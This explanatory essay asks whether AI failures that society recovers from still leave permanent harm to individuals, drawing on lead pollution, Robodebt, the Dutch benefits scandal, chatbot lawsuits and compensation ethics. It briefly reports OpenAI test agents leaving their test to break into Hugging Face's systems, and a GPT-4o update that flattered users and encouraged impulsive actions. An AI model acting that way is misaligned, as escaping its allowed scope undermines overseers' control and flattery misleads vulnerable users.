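All three of Apollo 1's crew died during that practice. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes the fire that broke out in their spacecraft during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable materials. They built a new spacecraft, which worked on 15 of its next 16 missions. The first attempt at a moon landing succeeded partly because of what NASA had learned from the fatal fire.

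Air safety improves in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the US aviation authority exhaustively investigates every airplane crash and keeps fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. What investigators learn from a crash protects later passengers but can't help the people who were on board.

They doubt that AI companies would learn as well as NASA, which understood its rocket well enough to find the faulty part. When an AI misbehaves, they argue, its developers retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. A disaster small enough to survive would also probably involve a fairly weak AI, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say the world urgently needed more powerful AI to defend itself.

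The history of the two pollutants partly supports their pessimism. The deaths at the Standard Oil refinery in 1924 were a clear warning about tetraethyllead, yet the United States took about half a century to start cutting back on leaded gasoline. Governments responded much faster to CFCs, adopting the Montreal Protocol less than two decades after scientists first raised the alarm. The faster response greatly reduced the number of future victims, but people already exposed to the extra UV still have a higher risk of skin cancer.

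Both sides of this debate are asking whether humanity gets another attempt. By that standard, non-existential failures range from a crashed program to a disaster that kills a million people. Grouping them together makes sense if the aim is to prevent extinction, but calling them recoverable is misleading if listeners think it means the victims will recover.

### Endurable for the world, terminal for a person

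The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already separated harm to humanity from harm to individuals in 2002. His paper *Existential Risks* sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people are in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly each would suffer, and gives an example of each combination.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
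| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

A risk is endurable if those affected can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it. It is terminal if it would kill them or irreversibly cripple them in a way that radically reduces their potential to live the life they want. Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes for one person include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison.

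An event can be endurable for humanity but terminal for some of its members. Bostrom acknowledges that a conventional world war or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade would be endurable globally, because humanity could eventually recover, but could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. Ozone loss is a milder case that humanity can easily cope with, but on EPA's projections it will kill roughly 11,000 Americans by 2100.

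Lead fits the grid less well, because a loss of five IQ points is permanent but is not the severe brain injury that Bostrom has in mind. The woman from the busy road can hold a job and raise a family with an IQ of 95, so her injury is endurable. The same loss might be terminal for someone if it left them unable to live independently. Bostrom's "endurable" covers both harms that heal and harms that people learn to live with, so an injury can be endurable even if nobody recovers from it.

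Even a global disaster that killed billions of people would be endurable by this definition if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom writes that even the worst catastrophes so far, such as the world wars and the Black Death, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He adds that they have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness.

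Bostrom calls these events tragic for the people immediately affected and warns that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable or very serious. He designed his grid to pick out the one category of risk from which nobody could learn by trial and error. It does that well, but it was not meant for deciding how much a society owes the people it has injured.

### Where companies and laws draw the line

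Companies and governments need more definite standards because they have to decide when someone must act. The best-known company standard is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses to decide which of its models' abilities need special safeguards. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

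OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. An ability has to meet five conditions before OpenAI tracks it most closely:

- There must be a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI must be able to measure it.
- The possible harm must be severe in the sense just given.
- The danger must be new, in that nobody could do the same thing with the tools of 2021.
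- The harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable".

OpenAI explains the last condition as harm that people feel immediately once it happens, or that is inevitable because there are no feasible measures to remedy it. Remedying a harm could mean stopping it from spreading, in which case leaded gasoline would not meet the condition, because its damage built up over decades and governments could halt it by banning the fuel. It could also mean healing the people already hurt, and leaded gasoline would then meet the condition, because no known treatment restores what a child loses to lead. The wording allows both readings, though the first fits a policy about preventing disasters more naturally.

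*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, raises a similar concern about AI that is very good at persuading people. The only technical reason he could find for leaving persuasion out of OpenAI's framework was the "instantaneous or irremediable" condition. He accepts that a company can reasonably exclude a harm that people can deal with once it starts, but he argues that persuasion could be impossible to stop or undo by the time anyone noticed it.

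California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with this and other laws, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. It omits serious injuries, the part of the law's definition most relevant to people who survive with permanent harm.

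New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor and legislators later agreed on changes that brought the act close to California's law.

Two other standards give more weight to whether harm is reversible. Under Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission must consider several factors when deciding whether to add a use of AI to its list of high-risk uses, including how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. The Act never counts damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This rule protects people with permanent injuries, but it doesn't distinguish those injuries from ones that heal, such as a sprained wrist.

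The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, come closest to the individual's point of view. They tell businesses to judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediable character. A harm is irremediable if the person affected cannot be restored to a position equivalent to the one they were in before. A harm can be severe without being bad in all three ways. A company that cannot tackle every harm at once should start with the most severe and with those that delay would make irremediable.

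| Standard | What it is for | Can harm to one person be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Deciding which abilities of AI models need special safeguards | No |
| California's SB 53 | Deciding which catastrophic risks large developers must manage | No, but developers must report a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Deciding which risks of critical harm large developers must manage | No |
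| EU AI Act, Article 7 | Deciding which uses of AI to add to the high-risk list | It counts, but the Commission also weighs how many people are affected |
| UN Guiding Principles | Deciding which harms a business should deal with first | Yes, if it is grave or irremediable |

The UN test can fail for children because it compares a person's position after the harm with their position before it. Someone who applied it literally could conclude that a toddler exposed to lead had lost nothing. As with individual recovery, the test has to compare the person with the adult they would otherwise have become.

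### What is a threshold for?

A threshold helps developers and regulators direct their limited attention. If every minor injury triggered the same duties as a possible epidemic, they would have less time for the epidemic. A harm below the threshold may still matter, and the person who suffered it can still sue under ordinary law. CDC's level for lead in children's blood also serves to direct attention, and a child just below it is not safe.

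Thresholds are misleading when people treat them as a measure of what matters. EPA called the lead contamination in Huntington Park minimal when it judged the soil by its old, higher threshold, but the children's exposure did not depend on which threshold officials chose.

A threshold for a single incident also misses harm spread across many small incidents. Suppose an AI system contributed to one death a day, each in a different town and for a slightly different reason. It would contribute to 365 deaths a year, but no single incident would come near 50. Leaded gasoline caused harm this way. Its most visible disaster, at the refinery in 1924, killed five people, a tenth of California's threshold, but the far greater harm was to children, from everyday driving.

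The thresholds for casualties and costs are also meant for planning which disasters a developer should prepare for before anyone is hurt. Ranking possible disasters by how many people they might harm is reasonable when nobody knows who the victims would be. After a disaster, the victims are particular people, and a planning rule is little help in working out what they need.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

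In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not intended them to leave the test. Society survived without difficulty, and OpenAI treated the incident as a warning. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed it as one of two developments that underscored AI's growing risks. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

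In response, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind, tightened the isolation of its research systems and began preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required.

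Christiano and Carlsmith expect this kind of learning. A failure that humanity could survive exposed a weakness, and the company spent time and money addressing it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that most of these measures contain or monitor the AI without explaining why it acted as it did, although OpenAI also listed more alignment research among its plans. The incident is decent evidence that a company will react to a warning, but much weaker evidence about whether the lessons would hold for a far more capable system.

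Society's recovery from the break-in was also easy to separate from the victims', because the immediate target was a company's computers. A company can rebuild its servers and replace its passwords, but nobody can make private information secret again once others have read it. If the agents had broken into a hospital's systems instead and a patient had died, OpenAI could have learned much the same lessons, and the failure would still have been recoverable for humanity.

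## Have AI failures done permanent harm to individuals?

At least two automated systems have done permanent harm by contributing to people's deaths. In 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman in Arizona. An Australian inquiry linked at least three suicides to an automated debt scheme. Uber stopped testing in Arizona and the Australian government stopped the scheme, which protected other people but could not reverse the deaths.

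Families also blame chatbots for several suicides, but by late October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. No one knows whether AI will do lasting harm to a whole generation of children, as lead did, and it will take decades to find out.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office helps parents pay for childcare. To look for fraud, it used an algorithm to score claims for risk, and officials investigated those with high scores. The office wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate frauds, according to Bouwmeester (2023) in *System failure in the digital welfare state*. The office demanded its money back, and many parents could not pay.

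Gerda and Jurgen Deceuninck added half an hour of childcare to one claim and deducted it from a later week. The tax office labelled them frauds, and their children went into care. "You can't compensate for that anymore," Gerda told DutchNews (2023), after nine years without her children.

The scandal became public in 2018. The tax office admitted its mistake and apologised, and by 2021 it no longer used this kind of risk profiling, according to an MP who spoke to DutchNews (2021). Some families were still apart after the profiling ended. Between 2015 and June 2022, the authorities placed 2,090 children of affected parents in care, and 645 were still living away from home at the end of that period, according to Statistics Netherlands figures reported in NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022). The Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered to victims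 of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023) gave a partial count of 1,819 children of 1,168 parents, based on court and tax records, and the government expected to find more.

None of these counts shows that the tax office caused the placements. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit scandal* (2022) points out that Statistics Netherlands had not examined the causes, and that its figures did not show whether affected families lost their children more often than other families. Many of the parents were single, and single parents may have more contact with child protection services anyway. Studies of lead exposure have the same confounding problem, because poor children take in more lead. The link is clear enough for some families, but the statistics do not show how many such families there are.

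The algorithm is also only part of the explanation. The affair dates back to 2004, but the tax office only started using the risk model in 2013. Officials decided to demand large repayments for small errors.

The finance ministry has struggled to direct compensation to the right people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports, citing officials' emails and sources, that the ministry paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. If so, at least €600 million went to people the scandal had not hurt. Money can clear victims' debts, but a child who comes home at 15 after nine years in care has still missed those years with their parents.

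### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, which Australia's welfare agency used to try to recover overpaid benefits, was much simpler than the Dutch system and involved no machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported every two weeks.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her yearly income is A$13,000, so the averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight and makes it look as if she hid A$6,500. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, she appears to owe

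13 × 0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$2,275,

although she received exactly what she was entitled to. (The amounts are invented.)

The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Eureka Street's *Robodebt* puts the number of people at 526,000 and says the scheme cost the government A$565 million instead of making money. On these figures, the average debt per person was between about A$3,300 and A$4,300.

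Critics attacked the Robodebt scheme heavily from the end of 2016, but it continued for another three years (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts based only on income averaging, and it later refunded the money.

The evidence of permanent harm is stronger in the Australian case than in the Dutch one, because a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, looked at individual deaths. RNZ (2023) reports that the commission found the policy had led to at least three known suicides and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". The mothers of two of the dead, men aged 22 and 28, gave evidence. An inquiry cannot prove what would have happened without the debt letters, but this one heard from witnesses over 11 months and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

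The commission also found that officials had reviewed the deaths one at a time, if at all. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* quotes its finding that the deaths did not prompt either responsible department to review the whole scheme. An official who examines a single suicide will usually find other troubles in the person's life and can reasonably doubt that a debt letter caused the death. The pattern is visible only across many cases, as is the loss of IQ points from lead exposure.

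The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, which may well protect future claimants, and the refunds restored most people's money. But nothing can remedy the harm done to the three families.

### A death in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software struck a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road in Tempe outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported its full investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

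The software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking for when the computer was in control, to avoid erratic driving, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). Braking was left to the human operator, who was looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. At that speed a car covers about 23 metres in 1.3 seconds, so hard braking might have made the collision less severe even if it could not have prevented it.

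The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. It also noted that the victim had taken drugs that can impair judgment. The software was therefore only one of several things that had to go wrong. No one disputes that the car hit her or that she died, which makes this the clearest case of irreversible harm involving an AI system.

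Uber immediately suspended its tests, then ended them in Arizona and moved to limited testing elsewhere. For the industry, this was an ordinary, recoverable failure, like the plane crashes that make later flights safer.

### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with photographs of known people. The software returns the faces that look most similar, but the right person may not be among them. Officers often then show one of these faces to a witness in a set of photographs. This is a weak check on the match, because the software has already picked out somebody who resembles the suspect, and the witness may well choose that person by mistake.

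In June 2026, a Florida crab fisherman named Robert Dillon sued three police agencies over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child in a city he had never visited. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the witness who picked him out had not seen the crime, and that the officer who sought the warrant left out evidence that would have cleared him. The police department later promoted the officer, according to the complaint. These are one side's allegations in a case that is still open.

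Dillon is one of 15 people in the United States publicly known to have suffered such an arrest, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, is not neutral because it represents some of them, but other cases have ended in payments or admissions. A Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to Randal Reid, who had spent nearly a week in jail (Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*). In Nevada, a Reno police officer testified that an arrest he had made based on a match should never have happened (Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*). The true number is probably higher, because people who are arrested may never learn that software produced their name.

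Most of these people got out of jail within days, but some of the harm has lasted. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a woman who lost her job because of her arrest and was still trying to recover five years later. Dillon says his night in jail "still haunts" him. It is hard to measure how long fear lasts, and five years of difficulty does not show that someone will never recover.

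Facial recognition has improved faster than police practice. Most known victims are Black, and many older algorithms made more errors on some racial groups than on others. The top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. But even a better algorithm returns a wrong face when the right one is not in the database. Dillon, who is white, was the victim of a match that officers failed to check.

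### The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that his long and intimate exchanges with its chatbots had caused his death. Other families filed similar suits, and in November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

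In the only substantial ruling, in May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward and held that the app was a product, at least where her claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge did not decide whether the claims were true. The parties then settled, and in October 2026 Garcia and three other families permanently ended their suits, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not in the court file.

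Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, can start again under new owners, a kind of recovery that its former users' families do not have. The company was once worth more than a billion dollars (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Its service is still running while it looks for a buyer, and Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its technology and other intellectual property (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). A court approved the rules for the sale on 4 November (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

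The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed the first prominent one in August 2025. On the same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In February 2026, a California court grouped together twelve cases in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August 2026, the judge approved the team of lawyers that will lead the cases (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves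 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The other two concern adults who became psychotic after months of conversations. Their lawyers say the adults are recovering but have scars that "may never heal", which leaves open whether the harm is permanent. Eight states also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on 14 October, following Florida in June. OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young users and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

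### Did the chatbots cause the deaths?

OpenAI reported that in a given week of 2025, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

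These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1 percent, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year, a change that death records could not reliably detect.

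A death after long conversations with a chatbot is, on its own, weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. The conversations can be much better evidence. A family may have every word the chatbot wrote, whereas a skin cancer patient has no record of which sunlight damaged the cell. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal person or discouraged them from seeking help, that is a serious failure whatever happened next. The record still cannot show whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. A civil court does not need certainty about this, but so far every case that might have tested it has been settled or is awaiting trial.

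Two studies also offer evidence that chatbots help some people. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a therapy chatbot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Their symptoms improved more over four weeks than those of people on a waiting list, and the difference remained at eight weeks. But staff monitored the conversations, so the trial is weak evidence about general chatbots. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. These students had chosen the app and kept using it, so the survey missed anyone who had stopped after being badly harmed.

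Chatbots have probably contributed to some deaths and helped prevent others, though this has not been proved. Any deaths prevented would not make up for the loss to the families of those who died.

### How quickly OpenAI changed ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much too agreeable. It flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

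Few industries can correct a product for hundreds of millions of people in days, but withdrawing the update changed only what ChatGPT wrote afterward. Nobody knows whether anyone made an irreversible decision during those three days, or how many people did. Many of the suits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o's design over many months, not only this update.

In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model again, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent, so 20 to 35 percent of them remained. Like a fall in children's blood lead, the reduction describes current exposure. It is good news for future users, but it contains no information about people ChatGPT may already have hurt.

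### Could AI leave a mark on a generation?

In the cases so far, individuals suffered a great deal. Lead, by contrast, did most of its damage by taking a few IQ points from nearly everyone. AI could do something similar if relying on it keeps children from learning skills, or if they grow attached to chatbots at the expense of friends.

The best evidence on learning comes from experiments. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish secondary school pupils AI help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than pupils with no AI help, but 17 percent lower in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores more than the ordinary chatbot did, and did not clearly lower exam scores. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*,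 Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard students learned more physics from a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. Whether AI helps or hinders learning seems to depend heavily on how it is set up.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) attracted far more attention. People who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing than people who wrote unaided, and were worse at quoting their own essays afterwards. We would expect both results from anyone who did less of the work, and neither is evidence of injury.

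*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that adults who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so heavy use could have caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

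| Study | Participants | Design | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils | Randomised | Four lessons, with an exam straight after each |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 university students | Randomised, with each student trying both methods | Two lessons |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 adults, 18 of them in the last session | Three groups | Four months |
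| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Randomised by type of chatbot | Four weeks |
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 teenagers | Survey | One occasion |

None of these studies could show permanent harm, and only two of the five focused on people under 18. An exam an hour after practice measures what pupils learned that day, and they could learn the rest the following week. In the Dunedin study, 34 years passed between the blood test at age 11 and the brain scan at 45. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so as of late 2026 nobody has used it for much more than four years.

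Size matters as well. To have a good chance (80 percent) of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about

16 / *d*²

people in each. A loss of two IQ points, roughly what the Dunedin study found for each extra 5 µg/dL of lead, is 0.13 standard deviations and would take about 900 people per group. With 18 per group, as in the essay study, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points. A generation could lose as much to AI as it lost to lead without any study of that size noticing.

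There is reason to expect milder harm from AI than from lead, because a pupil who let a chatbot do her algebra can practise later, whereas a toddler exposed to lead cannot repeat the pruning of synapses. This reasoning is weaker for very young children, who learn to talk and to read other people's feelings in a few early years. A cohort effect is possible, but there is currently no direct evidence for it.

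### How far does the comparison with lead hold?

The pollution and AI cases are most alike in that people could stop the exposure far sooner than they could repair the harm, if they could repair it at all. They also measured success by conditions for people who came later, such as clean air, a lower error rate or a new version of ChatGPT, and this left out the people already injured.

| | Leaded gasoline | Automated decisions | Chatbots |
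|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to stop the source | Over 70 years in the United States | Over four years for Robodebt | Days for the April 2025 update, much longer for other faults |
| What remains afterwards | Lead in bone and soil | Debts and records, until someone clears them | Nothing stored in the body |
| Benefit to the person exposed | None to health | Little or none to those wrongly accused | Considerable for some users |
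| Can we identify the victims? | Almost never | Usually | Sometimes, but the cause is in dispute |

The comparison with pollution extends to how officials respond to warnings. Officials reviewed the Robodebt deaths without reviewing the scheme, much as American regulators left leaded gasoline on sale for decades after the refinery deaths of 1924.

The comparison with pollution is weaker on biology, because lead stays in bone for decades and re-enters the blood, so the injury may continue long after the air is clean. A chatbot leaves nothing comparable in the body. The closest equivalent is a false record, such as an arrest that appears whenever an employer runs a background check, but a government can delete a record far more easily than a doctor can remove lead from bone.

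The comparison with pollution is even weaker on benefits. Breathing lead does children no good, so removing it from gasoline did not harm the health of the people exposed. Withdrawing a chatbot, however, could harm a user who relies on it for company or for help with depression. Researchers also have nothing like a dose-response curve for AI. Hours of use would be a poor measure of dose, because an hour with a patient tutor would count the same as an hour with a character that encourages despair.

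Finally, most of the people harmed by lead can't be identified individually, whereas many of those in the AI cases can. That makes it easier to compensate them and to hold somebody responsible. But the identified cases could also give a misleading picture of the harm, because deaths and arrests lead to lawsuits and news coverage, while nobody would sue over the loss of two IQ points. The Dunedin researchers could look for that kind of loss only because someone had tested the children's blood for lead at age 11 and kept the results. To find a similar effect of AI in the 2050s, researchers would need records of how today's children use it and of what those children could do before they started using it.

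## Does the recovery of the whole make up for lasting loss to some?

A society's recovery does not make up for permanent losses to some of its members, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A technology's benefits can still justify a risk of permanent harm, as they do for vaccines and ambulances. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such a risk by each person's chances of benefit and harm beforehand or by the worst losses that result. Leaded gasoline is unjustified by either standard, but many useful technologies are justified only by the first.

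### The view from the total

Bostrom calls even the world wars "mere ripples" partly because they did not determine humanity's long-term fate, whereas an existential disaster would have permanent consequences.

Some invented numbers show why the length of the future matters so much. Suppose humanity survives for another million years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living for 80 years. Then

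10 billion × 1,000,000 / 80 = 125 trillion

people have yet to be born. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million. An action that lowered the chance of early extinction by just one in a million would save 125 million future lives on average, more than the war took. Anyone who counts all these lives equally has a strong reason to put preventing extinction first. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb to that effect, which he calls Maxipok: make it as likely as possible that humanity avoids existential disaster. He accepts that there are other moral aims as well.

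Pollution hardly matters by this rule. Bostrom suggests that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas with self-replicating machines a single breach could be fatal. He is right about the survival of humanity, but by EPA's estimates, even a limited breach like the CFC-11 emissions of the 2010s causes thousands of extra skin cancers.

Harm to a small share of a large population can also be a large harm. If the future held twice as many people, the roughly 11,000 Americans likely to die because of ozone loss would be half as large a share of humanity, but each would lose just as much.

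As a utilitarian, Peter Singer judges actions by the total well-being they produce, but he has criticised this emphasis on extinction. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warns that it can make today's problems seem almost insignificant and be used to excuse almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival. He recalls that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, though he does not suggest that anyone now worried about extinction would accept atrocities. He recommends reducing the risk in ways that also help people alive today, such as fighting poverty and improving education.

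Readers who replied to Singer on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that fighting poverty would reduce the risk of extinction as much as research aimed directly at that risk. One added that people could misuse any moral view that ranks problems by importance, including Singer's own view of farm animals. Both replies are fair. Singer's warning is a good reason to be careful when judging outcomes by their total, but it does not show that adding up gains and losses is a mistake.

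### Whose loss and whose gain?

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that larger gains to others do not make up for some people's losses. A patient can sensibly accept a painful operation to live longer, because the same person has the pain and the extra years. Rawls objected that utilitarians reason about society in the same way, as if everyone's gains and losses belonged to one person, and so ignore the separateness of persons.

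Robert Nozick, who disagreed with Rawls about much else, made a similar objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a society consists of different people with their own lives, not a single being that accepts a sacrifice now and enjoys the reward later. Using one person for the benefit of others therefore benefits only the others.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes an example from C. S. Lewis. If two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, we can say that the room contains twice as much pain, but nobody in it feels twice as much. Similarly, the 824 million IQ points that Americans lost are a total that no single person bore. No single person gets the whole recovery either, and the woman from the busy road benefits only from whatever part of it reaches her.

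Lewis's example counts more strongly against letting many small gains outweigh one person's large loss than against considering numbers at all. The number of people in pain can still matter. Two toothaches are worse than one, and a dentist who can treat either two patients or one has a good reason to treat the two.

### Winners who could pay but don't

In the late 1930s, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them.

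Suppose leaded gasoline saves 10,000 drivers $10 each, while a child who lives beside their route loses five IQ points. At Gould's price of $17,815 per point, the child loses $89,075. The drivers gain $100,000, so they could pay her in full and have $10,925 left. The fuel passes the test even if she receives nothing. With 8,000 drivers, the gain would be $80,000 and the fuel would fail, although her loss would be the same.

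Everyone might be better off if the drivers compensated her. Without that payment, the test shows only that the drivers gained more than she lost, and she is still worse off.

Defenders of the test can reply that governments adopt many policies, so people who lose from one will usually gain from others. This argument is reasonable for small, scattered losses, such as a slightly longer drive to work. It is less convincing for lead, because American children with high exposure were more likely to be poor and may have lost out from other policies too. Lower ability could also make later opportunities harder for them to use.

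Leaded gasoline may well have failed the test anyway, because the lost IQ points would be worth trillions of dollars at Gould's price, though that price is doubtful.

### What compensation can do

Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, divides policies into three groups. A society may carry out some policies without compensating the people affected, such as closing an unsafe factory or quarantining someone with smallpox. It may carry out others only if it compensates them, and it must not carry out the rest even with compensation.

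Goodin also distinguishes compensation that gives people other means to the same ends from compensation that gives them different ends to pursue. If a keen runner loses a leg, a good artificial leg may let her run again, whereas a long holiday gives her some other pleasure. She might be equally happy either way, but after the holiday she still can't run.

The refunds to victims of Robodebt were simpler than either kind, because they returned the money itself. Special education gives a child exposed to lead other means to the same end, doing well at school. Some Dutch parents lost years with their children, and money could only give them something different in place of that time. A payment after a suicide may help the family, but it cannot compensate the person who died.

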